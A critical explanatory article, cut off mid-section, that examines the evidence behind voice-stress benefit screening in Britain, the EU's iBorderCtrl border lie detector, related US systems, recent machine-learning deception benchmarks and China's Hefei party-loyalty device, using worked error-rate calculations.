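When people are aroused or under stress, their muscles tighten and their voices tend to rise in pitch. Older voice stress analysers were also supposed to detect microtremors, tiny muscle vibrations that change under stress. Physiologists had found such tremors in the arms, legs and fingers, but a 1981 study by Shipp and Izdebski found no evidence of them in the voice, according to Columbia University's slides on the research, *Charlatanry in Forensic Speech Science*.

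The British trials used a newer product, Layered Voice Analysis, from the Israeli company Nemesysco. The company says the software goes beyond stress and detects "brain activity traces" in the voice, which it turns into 120 emotional parameters. The method in the company's patent starts with a digital recording, which stores the sound wave as a series of numbers. The software counts "thorns", where one number is higher or lower than both its neighbours, and "plateaus", where the numbers stay nearly level. It then compares these counts and some simple statistics with the speaker's baseline.

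Two Swedish phoneticians, Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda, examined the patent and found no reason to think the method could work. Their 2007 paper, *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, placed such products "at the astrology end of the validity spectrum". Ministry of Truth's *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, a critical blog post, summarises their argument. The software uses low-quality samples and filters out most of the useful information in speech. The thorns and plateaus it counts are largely by-products of digitising the sound, and no known theory links them to emotion, let alone lying.

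If they are right, background noise and the quality of the phone line should affect the result. Staff in the trials told Adams and colleagues that the software beeped at wind, televisions, children, coughs and even the operator's own voice.

When the government announced the trials, it said that comparing callers with their own normal voice would prevent shyness or nervousness from triggering a flag, according to 4NI's *Benefit fraudsters face lie detector tests* (2007). This would help callers who are equally nervous throughout the call, but not an honest claimant who gives an address calmly and then becomes anxious when asked about savings because a mistake could cost them their rent money.

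### The legal threat

Nemesysco demanded that the journal's British publisher, Equinox, withdraw the article. The Local (2009) reported that Equinox removed the full text from its website and left only the abstract. In a December 2008 note, Equinox said that the company and its founder, Amir Liberman, had complained that the article was highly defamatory and inaccurate, and that the authors had not given them a chance to comment. Liberman also called the article a personal attack rather than a scientific analysis, according to Physics Today's *Voice analyzer paper sparks lawsuit threat* (2009).

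Lacerda replied that they had expected a rebuttal "in the academic literature, not in court", according to Vetenskap & Allmänhet's *Swedish researchers silenced by English law* (2010). Liberman had some reason to object to the tone, since "charlatanry" suggests dishonesty, which an analysis of a patent cannot show. But the tone has no bearing on whether the software works, and the publisher withdrew the article without any court ruling on its accuracy. A stronger objection is that a patent may not describe everything in the finished product, and answering it requires testing the product itself.

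### The Oklahoma jail study

The US Justice Department's research agency had already paid for such a test. In February and March 2006, researchers in Oklahoma asked 319 people who had recently been arrested whether they had used drugs. They analysed the answers with Layered Voice Analysis and with an older rival, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer, then compared the results with urine tests. Damphousse, in *Voice Stress Analysis*, reports that the programs caught 15 per cent of the people who lied. They also wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of those who told the truth, so they correctly passed 91.5 per cent. The average of the two success rates is

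(15 + 91.5) / 2 ≈ 53 per cent,

and a coin toss would score 50.

These error rates would make a flag nearly worthless in a benefits office. If 100 of 1,000 callers were lying, the software would flag 15 of the liars and about 77 honest callers. Only 16 per cent of the flagged callers would be lying, compared with 10 per cent of all callers. The software would miss the other 85 liars, and a council that relied on it would fast-track their claims.

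The researchers sent the recordings to examiners certified in each program, so beginners' mistakes do not explain the result. The full report, *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis*, also compared the experts' readings with those of novices and found correlations of only 0.11 to 0.52, so the outcome depended heavily on who read the output. People answering a researcher's questions may have feared being caught less than a fraudster would, and so shown less stress. That might explain some of the missed lies, but false positives would be no less likely when honest people have more to lose.

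The arrestees were much less likely to lie than people in an earlier study that used the same procedure in the same county without voice analysis. The researchers saw this as evidence for the bogus pipeline effect, in which people lie less because they believe a lie detector is testing them. The two groups came from different years and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so something else may have contributed.

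A 2003 study for the US Defense Department and a later one by Elkins, an American researcher, also found that the company's software failed to separate lies from truth, according to Ministry of Truth. But when the researchers analysed the software's raw measurements separately, some differed between liars and truth-tellers in both studies. Elkins thought this might reflect higher pitch and greater mental effort. The 2003 researchers warned that they had fitted their formulas to answers they already knew, and that only new data could show whether the formulas worked.

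### The government's evaluation

In Harrow's early results, the system rated 119 people as high risk, 12 per cent of those assessed. Investigators found that 43 of the 119 were receiving the wrong amount of benefit, according to TechRadar's *Voice recognition scheme traps benefit scammers*. The council said these findings had saved it £336,711. The other 76 people, or 64 per cent of those rated high risk, were false positives. The job centre trial in Nottinghamshire did about as badly, since almost two-thirds of its high-risk applicants were genuine, according to a BBC report quoted in Azara Blog's *Government drops phone-based lie detection system in job centres* (2009).

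The value of a 36 per cent success rate among flagged claimants depends on how many of the other claimants were also receiving the wrong amount. If only 5 per cent were, the flags were informative, but if 36 per cent were, picking names at random would have worked as well. With the error rates from the jail study, the software alone would produce Harrow's result if about 24 per cent of everyone assessed had the wrong benefit. The actual share may have been lower, and the operators' own judgement may have improved the results.

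The national evaluation tried to fill this gap by giving just under 10 per cent of low-risk claimants, chosen at random, the same checks as high-risk ones. In Coventry and Doncaster, officers also visited some flagged claimants without knowing what they had said on the phone, so that the first operator's suspicions would not influence them. The department published its results in November 2010. They covered 45,000 calls and 23 trials, as The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats* reported. Ministry of Truth quotes the results for each kind of call:

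| Kind of call | Trials | Strong positive | Weak positive | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New claims | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Changes in circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 10 | 8 |

Some of the positive results may have been luck, because some trials were very small. In the department's data, Windsor and Maidenhead made 297 calls and rated 13 claimants as high risk. The data were also unreliable. The council's own figures showed 403 calls in the first six months, more than the department had recorded for the whole trial.

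The department said it could not show that voice risk analysis worked "effectively and consistently" on benefit claims, and decided not to use it. A spokeswoman called it "not very good value for money". The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology adds that the department was planning to deal with more claimants online, which made any telephone system less useful. The company involved said the technology works when councils implement and manage it properly, and blamed the poor results on inconsistent practice.

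The evaluation did not settle that argument, because it treated the phone call, the script, the operator's judgement and the software as a single process. The department told the blogger that nobody had published research on using the technology for benefit claims, and that its system also included "intelligent questioning". This was a reasonable case for trying phone interviews, but not for buying the software. The department could have tested what the software added by having some operators make the same calls without it.

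Staff told Adams and colleagues that speaking to claimants by phone was the most useful part of the process, followed by the script, then the behaviours, and lastly the beeps. A success story from the department's own newsletter, described in a post on the welfare rights forum rightsnet, seems to support them. An operator overheard a claimant who was on hold asking someone what to say, and the claimant later admitted that the two of them were a couple.

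### Use after the trials

Councils still used the system after the department's decision. About two years later, Southwark Council in London said it had caught nearly 4,000 people wrongly claiming council tax discounts and saved more than £1.4 million in four months. That is about £350 a person. As in Harrow, the total does not show how many people the council would have found by making the same phone calls without the software.

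The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported in 2011 that some insurers used voice analysis on motor and household claims, and might tell customers only that calls could be recorded for training or monitoring. Allianz considered using it for motor claims, but decided that ordinary fraud checks were better value and worried that customers would feel under suspicion. For similar reasons, Zurich did not use it either. Personnel Today's *Queen's Speech* reported that experts had suggested employers could use the technology on staff who phoned in sick.

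## Automated deception detection at European borders

From September 2016 to August 2019, the European Union paid the full €4.5 million cost of iBorderCtrl, a border control project that included software meant to detect lies in travellers' faces. The 13 partners included police forces, border guards, universities and technology companies, according to *iBorderCtrl*, a profile by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. Travellers could take the test at home because it needed only a webcam, much as British councils had needed only a phone line to analyse claimants' voices.

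The project's final report, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, gives the main aim as faster border crossings with more secure checks. Border officers in Hungary, Latvia and Greece tried the system in two rounds of pilots. It also checked passports, faces and palm veins, but to confirm travellers' identities, not to detect lies.

### The interview and the risk score

Before their journey, travellers logged on to a website, uploaded their documents and answered questions from an animated border guard about their surname, citizenship and purpose of travel while the webcam recorded their faces. The designers wanted the guard to appear more sceptical when the software flagged a possible lie. This could have made false positives more likely, because honest people may react to an interviewer who seems suspicious.

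The website then issued a code for the traveller to show at the border. A human guard scanned it with a handheld device, took fingerprints and compared the traveller's face with the passport. The device displayed the traveller's interview score out of 100. A separate program combined the lie detector's result with the other checks to classify the traveller by risk. The system could also use Twitter data from travellers who agreed. Higher-risk travellers would get a longer check than low-risk ones. The guard made the final decision.

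### How Silent Talker works

The lie detector was a version of Silent Talker, which researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University invented in the early 2000s and later patented. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the border version. It uses several neural networks, which are programs that find patterns in examples. Some locate the head and eyes in each frame of video, and others classify their state, such as whether the left eye is open, half closed or closed. The software tracks 38 of these measurements for one second, or 30 frames, and summarises them as 38 numbers.

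A final network, the deception classifier, turns each list into a value d between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The score for an answer is the average over its n usable one-second windows:

D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n.

An answer counts as truthful if D is −0.05 or lower, deceptive if D is +0.05 or higher, and unknown if D is in between.

The developers call the movements microgestures and distinguish them from micro-expressions, which some psychologists believe reveal hidden emotions. A microgesture can be as slight as one eye half closing, and none indicates lying by itself. The classifier searches for combinations that accompanied lying in its training examples. O'Shea and colleagues consider this a strength because the software does not depend on a psychologist's theory about particular gestures. But the training examples are then the only reason to trust the result, and no theory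 explains why a pattern found among volunteers should hold among travellers.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, also question whether the camera was fast enough. Micro-expressions last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second, and researchers typically film them at 200 frames a second. At iBorderCtrl's 30 frames a second, the shortest would last 1.2 frames. The objection is weaker if the software relies on slower movements, such as head turns.

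### Training and testing on 32 people

O'Shea and colleagues trained the classifier on 32 volunteers, 22 men and 10 women. They described 22 of the volunteers as white European and 10 as Asian or Arabic. Everyone packed a suitcase with holiday items and answered 13 questions from a still picture of the guard. A researcher controlled when each question played.

Fifteen volunteers told the truth about their identity and luggage. The other 17 received a false name, a short life story and an invented relative. An accomplice of the researchers also put a forbidden item in a perfume box in each of these volunteers' suitcases. The item could be seeds, soap powder standing in for drugs, or a test tube of pretend infectious material. Some of those with the test tube watched a video about turning the material into a weapon, intended to raise the emotional stakes.

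The recordings yielded 86,586 lists of measurements, about 2,700 per person. If the one-second windows did not overlap, that many would require 45 minutes of video per person, far more than 13 short answers are likely to take. The windows therefore probably overlapped heavily, which would have made many of the lists nearly identical.

O'Shea and colleagues reported two accuracy figures. For the higher one, they set aside a random tenth of the lists for testing, and the best network classified almost 97 per cent of them correctly. But the network had trained on other moments from the same people, often perhaps a fraction of a second away. Because each volunteer was in either the truthful or the deceptive group, the network could do well by picking up a person's habits without detecting lies.

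In a harder test, the researchers trained the network on 30 of the 32 volunteers and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times. Accuracy fell to 75.55 per cent for truthful volunteers and 73.66 per cent for deceptive ones. These are the relevant figures for a border, where the software would assess people it had not been trained on. The percentages appear to be the share of each person's answers that the software classified correctly, since a verdict on the whole person would be either right or wrong.

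| Test | Truthful volunteer | Correct | Deceptive volunteer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 100% | Man | 57% |
| 2 | Man | 50% | Woman | 36% |
| 3 | Man | 50% | Woman | 100% |
| 4 | Man | 90% | Woman | 100% |
| 5 | Man | 100% | Man | 10% |
| 6 | Man | 72% | Man | 100% |
| 7 | Man | 100% | Woman | 100% |
| 8 | Woman | 38% | Woman | 100% |
| 9 | Man | 80% | Man | 60% |

The results vary too much to give a precise estimate of accuracy. If the nine tests are independent, a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval is about 57 to 94 per cent for truthful people and about 47 to 100 per cent for deceptive ones. The second range includes 50 per cent, the accuracy expected from guessing. The researchers had also set the cut-offs for D by hand, using data from the same experiment, so data from the supposedly unseen volunteers may have influenced the cut-offs.

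The software may also have associated being a woman with lying. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that gender was one of the 38 inputs. Seven of the ten women in the experiment were in the deceptive group, compared with 10 of the 22 men, so a network could improve its accuracy by treating women as more suspect. The results are consistent with this. Among truthful volunteers, the software was least accurate on the only woman tested. Its accuracy averaged 87 per cent in the five tests with a deceptive woman, against 57 per cent in the four with a deceptive man. The samples are far too small to prove a bias, but the results gave the project a reason to look for one before using the software on travellers.

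O'Shea and colleagues called this initial work and acknowledged that the group was small and unbalanced. They had not yet tuned the classifier, and they expected a larger group to improve accuracy on people outside the group. Those limits are reasonable in a first experiment, but they made the study a poor basis for trying the software at borders. The researchers planned to adjust the cut-offs again after the first runs of the pilot.

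### An honest traveller's result

In 2019 a reporter took the test before crossing from Serbia into Hungary and answered every question honestly. The software classified four of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48, according to The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). A Hungarian police officer told her the system recommended further checks, though nobody carried them out. The system did not usually show travellers their results, so she had to file a request under European privacy law to see hers.

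One case cannot establish an error rate, and the pilot may have used a later version of the software. But her result was close to what the published accuracy predicts for an honest person. If the software misjudges 24.45 per cent of truthful answers, the expected number of errors in 16 answers is

16 × 0.2445 ≈ 3.9.

In the nine tests on strangers, four of the truthful volunteers had at least a quarter of their answers misclassified. A rule that sends people for further checks after four suspicious answers out of 16 would therefore flag many honest travellers.

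The test was voluntary during the pilots, and the project argued on its website that problems such as discrimination "therefore cannot occur". Consent protects people who are free to refuse, but it does not make the software equally accurate for everyone who agrees. Giovanni Buttarelli, who then headed the EU's data protection watchdog, told The Intercept he was concerned that the software might discriminate by ethnic origin.

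### A day at a busy crossing

Suppose 10,000 people a day use a crossing, all of them take the test, and the published rates apply to whole travellers, as Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik assume. The software would then flag 73.66 per cent of liars and 24.45 per cent of honest people.

| Share of travellers lying | Liars flagged | Honest travellers flagged | Share of flagged who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|
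| 5% | 368 of 500 | 2,323 | 13.7% |
| 1% | 74 of 100 | 2,421 | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 2,443 | 0.3% |

In each case, the software flags between 2,300 and 2,450 honest travellers a day. If a further check takes ten minutes, checking 2,443 travellers takes about 407 hours, or 51 eight-hour shifts, every day. This seems unlikely to speed up the crossing. The project could have required more suspicious answers before flagging anyone, but the software would then have missed more liars.

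A negative result adds little reassurance. If 5 per cent of travellers lie, about 98 per cent of those who pass are telling the truth, compared with 95 per cent of all travellers. Half of the flagged travellers would be lying only if about one in four of all travellers lied.

The project's defenders could reply that a flag leads only to further scrutiny, and that guards can also use documents and biometric checks. This would reduce the harm from each error. It would also make the lie detector less necessary, since a false passport is better evidence of deception than blinking.

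The pilots could have replaced these estimates with real error rates, but the final report, published on CORDIS, gives no accuracy figures. It calls the results of individual modules "very interesting and promising." According to Patrick Breyer's *iBorderCtrl*, the EU's home affairs commissioner admitted in answer to parliamentary questions that the project had not evaluated how many people the software classified as possible liars, how often it was wrong, or whether it made more errors with some groups.

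### Patrick Breyer's lawsuit

Breyer, a German civil liberties activist who became a member of the European Parliament in July 2019, used the EU's freedom of information rules to request the project's authorisation papers, ethics reports, legal assessment, publicity plans and results. The European Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant, released some of the material in January 2019. It withheld the rest, mainly to protect the partners' commercial interests, and Breyer sued in March.

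In December 2021 the General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice in the EU's court system, annulled part of the agency's refusal. According to a case summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agency had failed to examine the request for the authorisation papers. The judges also found that commercial interests did not justify the agency's decision to withhold passages on general questions that would arise however the system was designed, and that marking a document as confidential was not enough to keep it secret.

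However, the General Court let the agency withhold the partners' assessments of the legal and ethical implications of iBorderCtrl itself, although the public could read about the problems of lie detection in general. The judges accepted that the public had an interest in the results of EU-funded research, but thought that the rules requiring participants to publish results were enough to serve that interest. Despite those rules, the project's public report does not include an error rate, which is the most important result.

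EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the ruling in its statement *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*. It noted that the General Court had recognised a public interest in the democratic oversight of surveillance technology. Breyer called the outcome a partial success and appealed.

On appeal, he no longer disputed that the remaining material was commercially sensitive. He argued that the public interest in disclosure should prevail because taxpayers had funded the project, its science was in doubt and it threatened fundamental rights. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. It held that public funding could create a real interest in disclosure, but that this general ground did not outweigh the reasons for secrecy.

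The judges found fault with two parts of the lower court's reasoning, according to *Breyer Case* by the law firm De Bandt. The General Court had said that EU institutions and governments could ask for information about the results, but they must keep it confidential, so their access does not replace public access. The General Court had also relied on the partners' duty to respect fundamental rights. That duty does not show that the partners have respected those rights, so it cannot justify withholding the documents that would let the public check. Neither mistake changed the outcome, because the court had added both arguments only for completeness.

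The lawsuit led the agency to release about 45 documents, many heavily redacted. It continued to withhold the analysis of false positives and the safeguards against them, the passages on profiling and the risk of stigmatising groups, the technical design, the method of collecting personal data, and progress reports on the project's risks. AlgorithmWatch obtained a few more documents by repeating Breyer's request, but more than five years after the project ended, it still had no access to the detailed pilot results.

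Some of the redacted text became public after Patrick Breyer, with technical help, recovered blacked-out parts of iBorderCtrl's communication plan. According to the recovered text, "a statutory legal basis will be required" to use the technology at borders. The text also included a proposal to approach members of parliament and other officials to encourage such a law, which Breyer calls lobbying with research funds. The plan is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's statement that iBorderCtrl did not envisage "the piloting or deployment of an actually working system", although research projects often promote their work to policymakers. Another project document describes designing the system for quick real-world use.

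The project acknowledged on its website that such technologies could pose risks to human rights, which researchers would need to study and reduce "before a concept goes live" (Thomson Reuters Foundation, 2021). The courts ruled only on access to documents, so they did not decide whether a border lie detector would be lawful. The EU's later AI Act does not ban emotion recognition at borders. The EU also funded a successor project, TRESSPASS, which developed a module to look for signs of insincerity or nervousness in recorded interviews.

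### FAST and AVATAR

The United States had already tried two related approaches. One was Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST), which the Department of Homeland Security developed in the late 2000s. It was a checkpoint that used remote sensors to measure signals such as heartbeat, breathing, skin temperature and eye movement in order to pick out people who intended to cause harm. This is more ambitious than detecting a lie about the contents of a suitcase, which guards can check by opening it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the 2008 JASON review had found no scientific evidence that intent could be detected.

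AVATAR, short for Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time, more closely resembles iBorderCtrl. Travellers answer an animated officer at a kiosk, and software analyses their eyes, voice, posture and facial movements. According to Best Practice AI, a catalogue of AI projects, Homeland Security funded research on AVATAR in 2011–12 and allowed a trial at the Mexican border, but the system was too slow for large numbers of travellers. The AVATAR team also tested an early version with border guards from several EU countries in 2012.

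Some of AVATAR's laboratory experiments were more realistic than iBorderCtrl's, because participants actually committed the act they were supposed to hide and could earn a substantial bonus if a professional interviewer believed them. Verdict reported that Discern Science, the company selling AVATAR, claimed an accuracy of 70 to 92 per cent, while Airport Technology reported a claim of 80 to 85 per cent. At 70 per cent, the system would make more errors than Silent Talker did on strangers. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik note that little is known about the outcome of the border trials, or of a British trial in 2011 that used facial and thermal analysis at an immigration desk.

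### Whether newer models do better

Machine learning has advanced greatly since the Manchester experiment, so newer software might detect deception more reliably than Silent Talker did. The most useful evidence comes from tests on unfamiliar recordings, because a border system must handle people, cameras and situations that were not in its training data.

The SVC 2026 competition, which also tested remote pulse measurement, set this problem for lie detection from video and sound. Following the approach of its 2025 predecessor, it had teams train on some collections of recordings and be judged on others. Zhu and colleagues provided features from four collections:

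- 121 clips of defendants and witnesses, mostly from courtrooms
- 325 recordings of people describing pictures
- 320 videos of people talking about someone they liked or disliked
- 1,049 statements from a bluffing game on an American talk show

The first stage tested the software on 382 clips from a British comedy game show. Eighteen teams took part, and these were the top results from the second stage:

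| Team | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| xkxkxk | 71.4% | 63.9 |
| sqd | 57.6% | 7.7 |
| ahrior | 57.2% | 11.3 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the software picks out lies. It is high only if the software catches most lies and most of the clips it flags really are lies. For an F1 score written as a fraction, F, and an error rate, e, the share of all clips that are correctly detected lies is

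F × e / [2 × (1 − F)].

The second-placed team's software correctly identified a lie in only about two of every 100 clips (0.0769 × 0.4238 / (2 × 0.9231) ≈ 0.018). Its accuracy was 57.6 per cent, but nearly all its correct answers came from classifying truthful clips as truthful, and it missed almost all the lies.

The winning team did much better by using a large language model. Its software measured facial movements and apparent emotions, described them in words, and had the language model analyse the description for signs of mental effort, conflicting emotions and suppression. Its error rate of 28.65 per cent is clearly better than guessing, but its accuracy is still below the 75 per cent that O'Shea and colleagues reported for their own volunteers. If the same error rate applied to honest travellers, the software would flag about 2,860 of the 9,990 honest people in the example with ten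 liars. The software was also the best of 18 entries, so its score may partly reflect luck.

The recordings differ from border interviews. A comedian bluffing on television wants to entertain and has no reason to fear deportation. The courtroom clips involve higher stakes, but their labels as truthful or deceptive depend on verdicts and later exonerations, and courts make mistakes. A low score on these recordings gives good reason to doubt that the software works on travellers, but a high score would not prove that it does.

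A general-purpose AI model has also done poorly at detecting deception. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people were telling the truth. Its best accuracy was 57.7 per cent, on statements about feelings towards friends. Gemini 1.5 Flash is several generations behind the models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

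A better model may not solve the problem if liars and honest people do not differ reliably. According to the University of Würzburg's *Warning from the Scientific Community* (2024), the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer argue that decades of research have found no cue, or combination of cues, unique to deception. They do not rule out that AI could become accurate enough, and they support further research. They want controlled experiments, large, diverse training datasets, and validation on a large independent sample before anyone uses it outside the laboratory. Even then, they would limit it to highly structured situations, such as questioning a suspect about a particular crime, where an interviewer can rule out more alternative explanations for the person's behaviour.

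## The Hefei device for measuring loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party

In summer 2022 the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center, a state research centre in eastern China, announced a device that recorded Communist Party members' faces, brain activity and sweating while they studied political material. The device scored people's reactions to the party's message, whereas Europe's border software had assessed whether travellers' answers were true. Foreign news reports called it a loyalty test. The centre deleted its announcement after an outcry on Chinese social media, so the public evidence consists of a translated summary, descriptions of a video and second-hand reports.

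### The announcement

The video was titled "The Smart Political Education Bar", according to Huang (2022) in *China Boasts of 'Mind-reading' Artificial Intelligence that Supports 'AI-tocracy'*, a report for the US government broadcaster Voice of America. It showed a man at a kiosk scrolling through material that promoted party policy while software monitored his reactions. *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty*, from Radio Free Asia, another US-funded broadcaster, describes a researcher in white who sat at a screen, took a test and received a score with an analysis. Radio Free Asia dates the post to 30 June, while Huang dates it to 1 July, the anniversary of the party's founding.

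According to a written summary that remained available on the Internet Archive, the equipment combined facial expressions, EEG readings and skin conductance to measure "concentration, recognition and mastery" of political education, and organisers could use the data to improve their lessons. Biometric Update's *China develops face biometrics, AI tool to test Party member loyalty* mentions two scores, "emotional identification" and "learning attentiveness". Sankaran (2022), in *Scientists in China claim they developed AI to measure people's loyalty*, pointed out that no peer-reviewed study supported the claims. It is therefore unclear how the software weighted the three signals or what score it counted as good enough.

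Huang attributes the device to an artificial intelligence institute in Hefei. This may be the Anhui Institute of Artificial Intelligence, though the connection is unconfirmed. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the provincial government founded that institute under the plan for the Hefei centre, according to China Daily's *Anhui Institute of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

### A loyalty test or a teaching aid?

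The summary's three terms do not all describe loyalty. A person can concentrate on a lesson while disagreeing with it, and a hostile scholar may have mastered party doctrine better than most members. "Recognition" is closer to loyalty, especially if it translates the same term as "emotional identification", because it would then mean accepting the message, not just understanding it.

Crucially, the translations also differ on whether the device measures loyalty. In Radio Free Asia's version, it measures how far people feel grateful to the party and obey it, which is very like a loyalty test. In Huang's version, the centre wanted to strengthen members' determination to be grateful and obedient, which describes the purpose of the lessons. The press had some basis for its description in either case, because the lessons were meant to produce loyalty and the video showed one person receiving a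 score.

The centre's stated reason was that the quality of party activities had become a problem. Chinese universities also often struggle to engage students emotionally in political theory courses, according to *Measuring and analyzing the emotional engagement exhibited by chinese university students*, which used a questionnaire. A defender of the Hefei device could argue that people write what their teachers expect, and that sweating and brain activity are harder to fake.

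Sensors could also be more useful for assessing lessons than for assessing people. If each person's reading contains an independent random error of typical size σ, the error in the average for n people is

σ / √n.

Averaging measurements from a group of 43 would reduce the random error to less than a sixth of the error for one person. A device too inaccurate to judge one person might therefore show which of two lessons held the group's attention better. This use would also not require scoring individuals. Averaging would not remove an error that the whole group shared, for example if everyone pretended to be interested.

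Earlier projects had tested individuals more openly. A party school in Sichuan developed a system called Smart Red Cloud as early as 2017 to monitor members' reactions to political education and "calculate" their loyalty, according to a Chinese news report that Huang cites. In 2018 a township in Shandong opened a 700,000-yuan centre where members watched a ten-minute propaganda film, put on virtual reality headsets and took a test. Radio Free Asia's *China's Ruling Party Trials Virtual Reality Tests of Members' Loyalty* reports that the test included ten multiple-choice questions on doctrine and asked how far members agreed with statements such as "Those who don't engage in corruption will be marginalized." Party school experts then counselled members with problems by video call. The test apparently relied on members' answers, so anyone who knew the approved answers could give them.

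### The 43 party members and later research

The only people known to have tried the Hefei device were members of the team that developed it. Asia Financial, summarising a report in *The Times* of London, says the software monitored 43 party members on the team. Biometric Update says the centre had "encouraged" them to take party lessons under its observation. Their scores are not public, and it is not known whether they could refuse or whether a low score had consequences. The centre did not answer Voice of America's calls and emails.

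Even a full set of results from these 43 people would reveal little about accuracy. To find out how often the device detects disloyalty, researchers would need to test people they knew to be disloyal, and few members of a state research team would admit to that. Suppose all 43 were loyal and all of them passed. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the false positive rate could still be as high as

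3 / 43 ≈ 7 per cent.

The party has about 100 million members, so a rate of 7 per cent would mean flagging about seven million loyal people.

By late 2026, no further public information about the device seems to have appeared. There is no good evidence that the party used it beyond the research team, though the centre could have continued the work privately.

Other Chinese researchers have openly pursued a similar aim in classrooms, in work with no known link to Hefei. Shao and Mu's *Evaluation Method and Empirical Analysis* (August 2026) described software that scores how far students have absorbed political education by analysing their comments, their activity on the teaching platform and video of their faces. The software subtracts each student's usual expression, measured during five minutes of calm teaching, and looks for changes that accompany approved behaviour. For example, a student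 who smiles more while typing a comment that fits the official values gets credit for "emotional internalization". Teachers receive a colour-coded chart of each low-scoring student's weaknesses.

Shao and Mu tested the software on 120 students and found that its grades differed from those of three experts in only three cases. But the experts used the same criteria and could see only what the students did, so the agreement shows that software can imitate an expert's judgement of outward behaviour. The software's scores also correlated at 0.78 with marks on a later political case analysis, compared with 0.44 for a questionnaire. A student who had learned to give approved answers without believing them could do well on both the test and the case analysis.

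*Application and Effectiveness Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* describes a larger trial, which used faces, voices and text from 320 students in 36 political classes. It reports 92.7 per cent accuracy in recognising emotional states and a rise in student satisfaction from 67.3 to 89.8 per cent. Better teaching may explain the increase, but students who know that software is analysing their emotions may also be less willing to complain. Some Chinese academics acknowledge risks, including Ruan (2026), who supports using AI in political education in *Opportunities, challenges, and practice pathway of AI* but warns of privacy leaks and a loss of personal agency.

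### Whether sweating reveals political views

The best known attempt to link political attitudes to involuntary responses is a 2008 experiment by Douglas Oxley and colleagues. They showed frightening images, such as a spider on a person's face, to 46 people in Nebraska with strong political views, and measured their skin conductance. They also played sudden loud noises and recorded how hard the participants blinked. People who favoured policies such as military spending, the death penalty and tighter immigration controls sweated more at the images. *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, a research review by Dong, Lucifora and colleagues (2025), reports that their blinks were also stronger, but that this difference was not statistically significant.

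The experiment inspired Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues to study the subject in their own laboratories in Amsterdam and Philadelphia, as they describe in *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*. In 2018 they repeated it with 202 people in Philadelphia and found no correlation between conservatism and the response to threatening images. They had published their plan beforehand, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Replication study contradicts claim that conservatives have stronger physiological responses to threats* (2020), so they could not choose a convenient analysis after seeing the data. Their looser versions of the experiment, with 352 Americans and 81 Dutch people, did not support the original conclusion either.

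The difference in sample size matters. A study of 46 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation is about 0.40 or higher. With 202 people, the figure falls to about 0.20. Bakker and colleagues therefore cannot rule out a very weak link, but a weak link would be of little use for judging individuals. If political views and sweating both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the share of people whom a sweat reading would place in the correct half of the political range is

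1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

A correlation of 0.20 gives 56 per cent, and even 0.40 gives only 63 per cent. Guessing gives 50.

Dong and colleagues found that 11 of 19 studies supported a link between conservatism and sensitivity to threat, but that count includes studies that used questionnaires and other methods. Of the seven studies of bodily responses they describe, three found the link and three did not. The seventh, by Osmundsen and colleagues, found it for some measures of conservatism in the United States but for none in Denmark. A link that does not hold in both countries is a poor basis for a test in China.

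Osmundsen and colleagues also asked people how they felt about the images. These answers were more consistently related to social conservatism than the bodily measurements were. According to the British Psychological Society, the instruments in many earlier studies may not have measured sensitivity to fear at all.

### Reactions to political material

The Hefei device used party material, whereas Oxley and colleagues used images of spiders and wounds. An experiment by Dodd and colleagues, included in Dong and colleagues' review, is closer to the Hefei test. It measured people's skin conductance while they looked at images of politicians they liked and disliked. People on the right reacted more strongly to politicians they disliked, and people on the left to politicians they liked. A strong response to a politician could therefore come from an opponent or an admirer.

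A Czech pilot study, *Young adults fall for non-democratic ideology regardless of their education*, measured young people's reactions to photographs of political leaders. Because a face can provoke a reaction for reasons unrelated to politics, the researchers emailed participants descriptions of the leaders a week beforehand so that they would respond to the ideology as well as the face. The study had only ten participants, far too few to show that anyone could infer a person's beliefs from the readings.

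EEG readings may also change for reasons unrelated to loyalty. Nash and Leota (2021) note in *Political Orientation as Psychological Defense or Basic Disposition?* that earlier research had found conservatives sometimes more and sometimes less sensitive to unpleasant things. In their two experiments, conservatives, but not liberals, showed a larger brain response to bursts of noise after the researchers made them think about an economic threat. If party members respond similarly, worry about money could change a reading that an official interprets as a sign of loyalty.

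### Predicting ideology from brain scans

Brain scanners provide much more detailed data than a headset, and some results look impressive. In 2014 Ahn and colleagues scanned 83 people as they looked at disgusting, threatening and pleasant pictures. They reported that the brain's response to a single disgusting picture was enough to predict a person's ideology accurately. In 2022 Yang and colleagues scanned 174 people at rest and during several tasks, most of them unrelated to politics. Their software predicted a person's ideology about as well as the parents' politics does.

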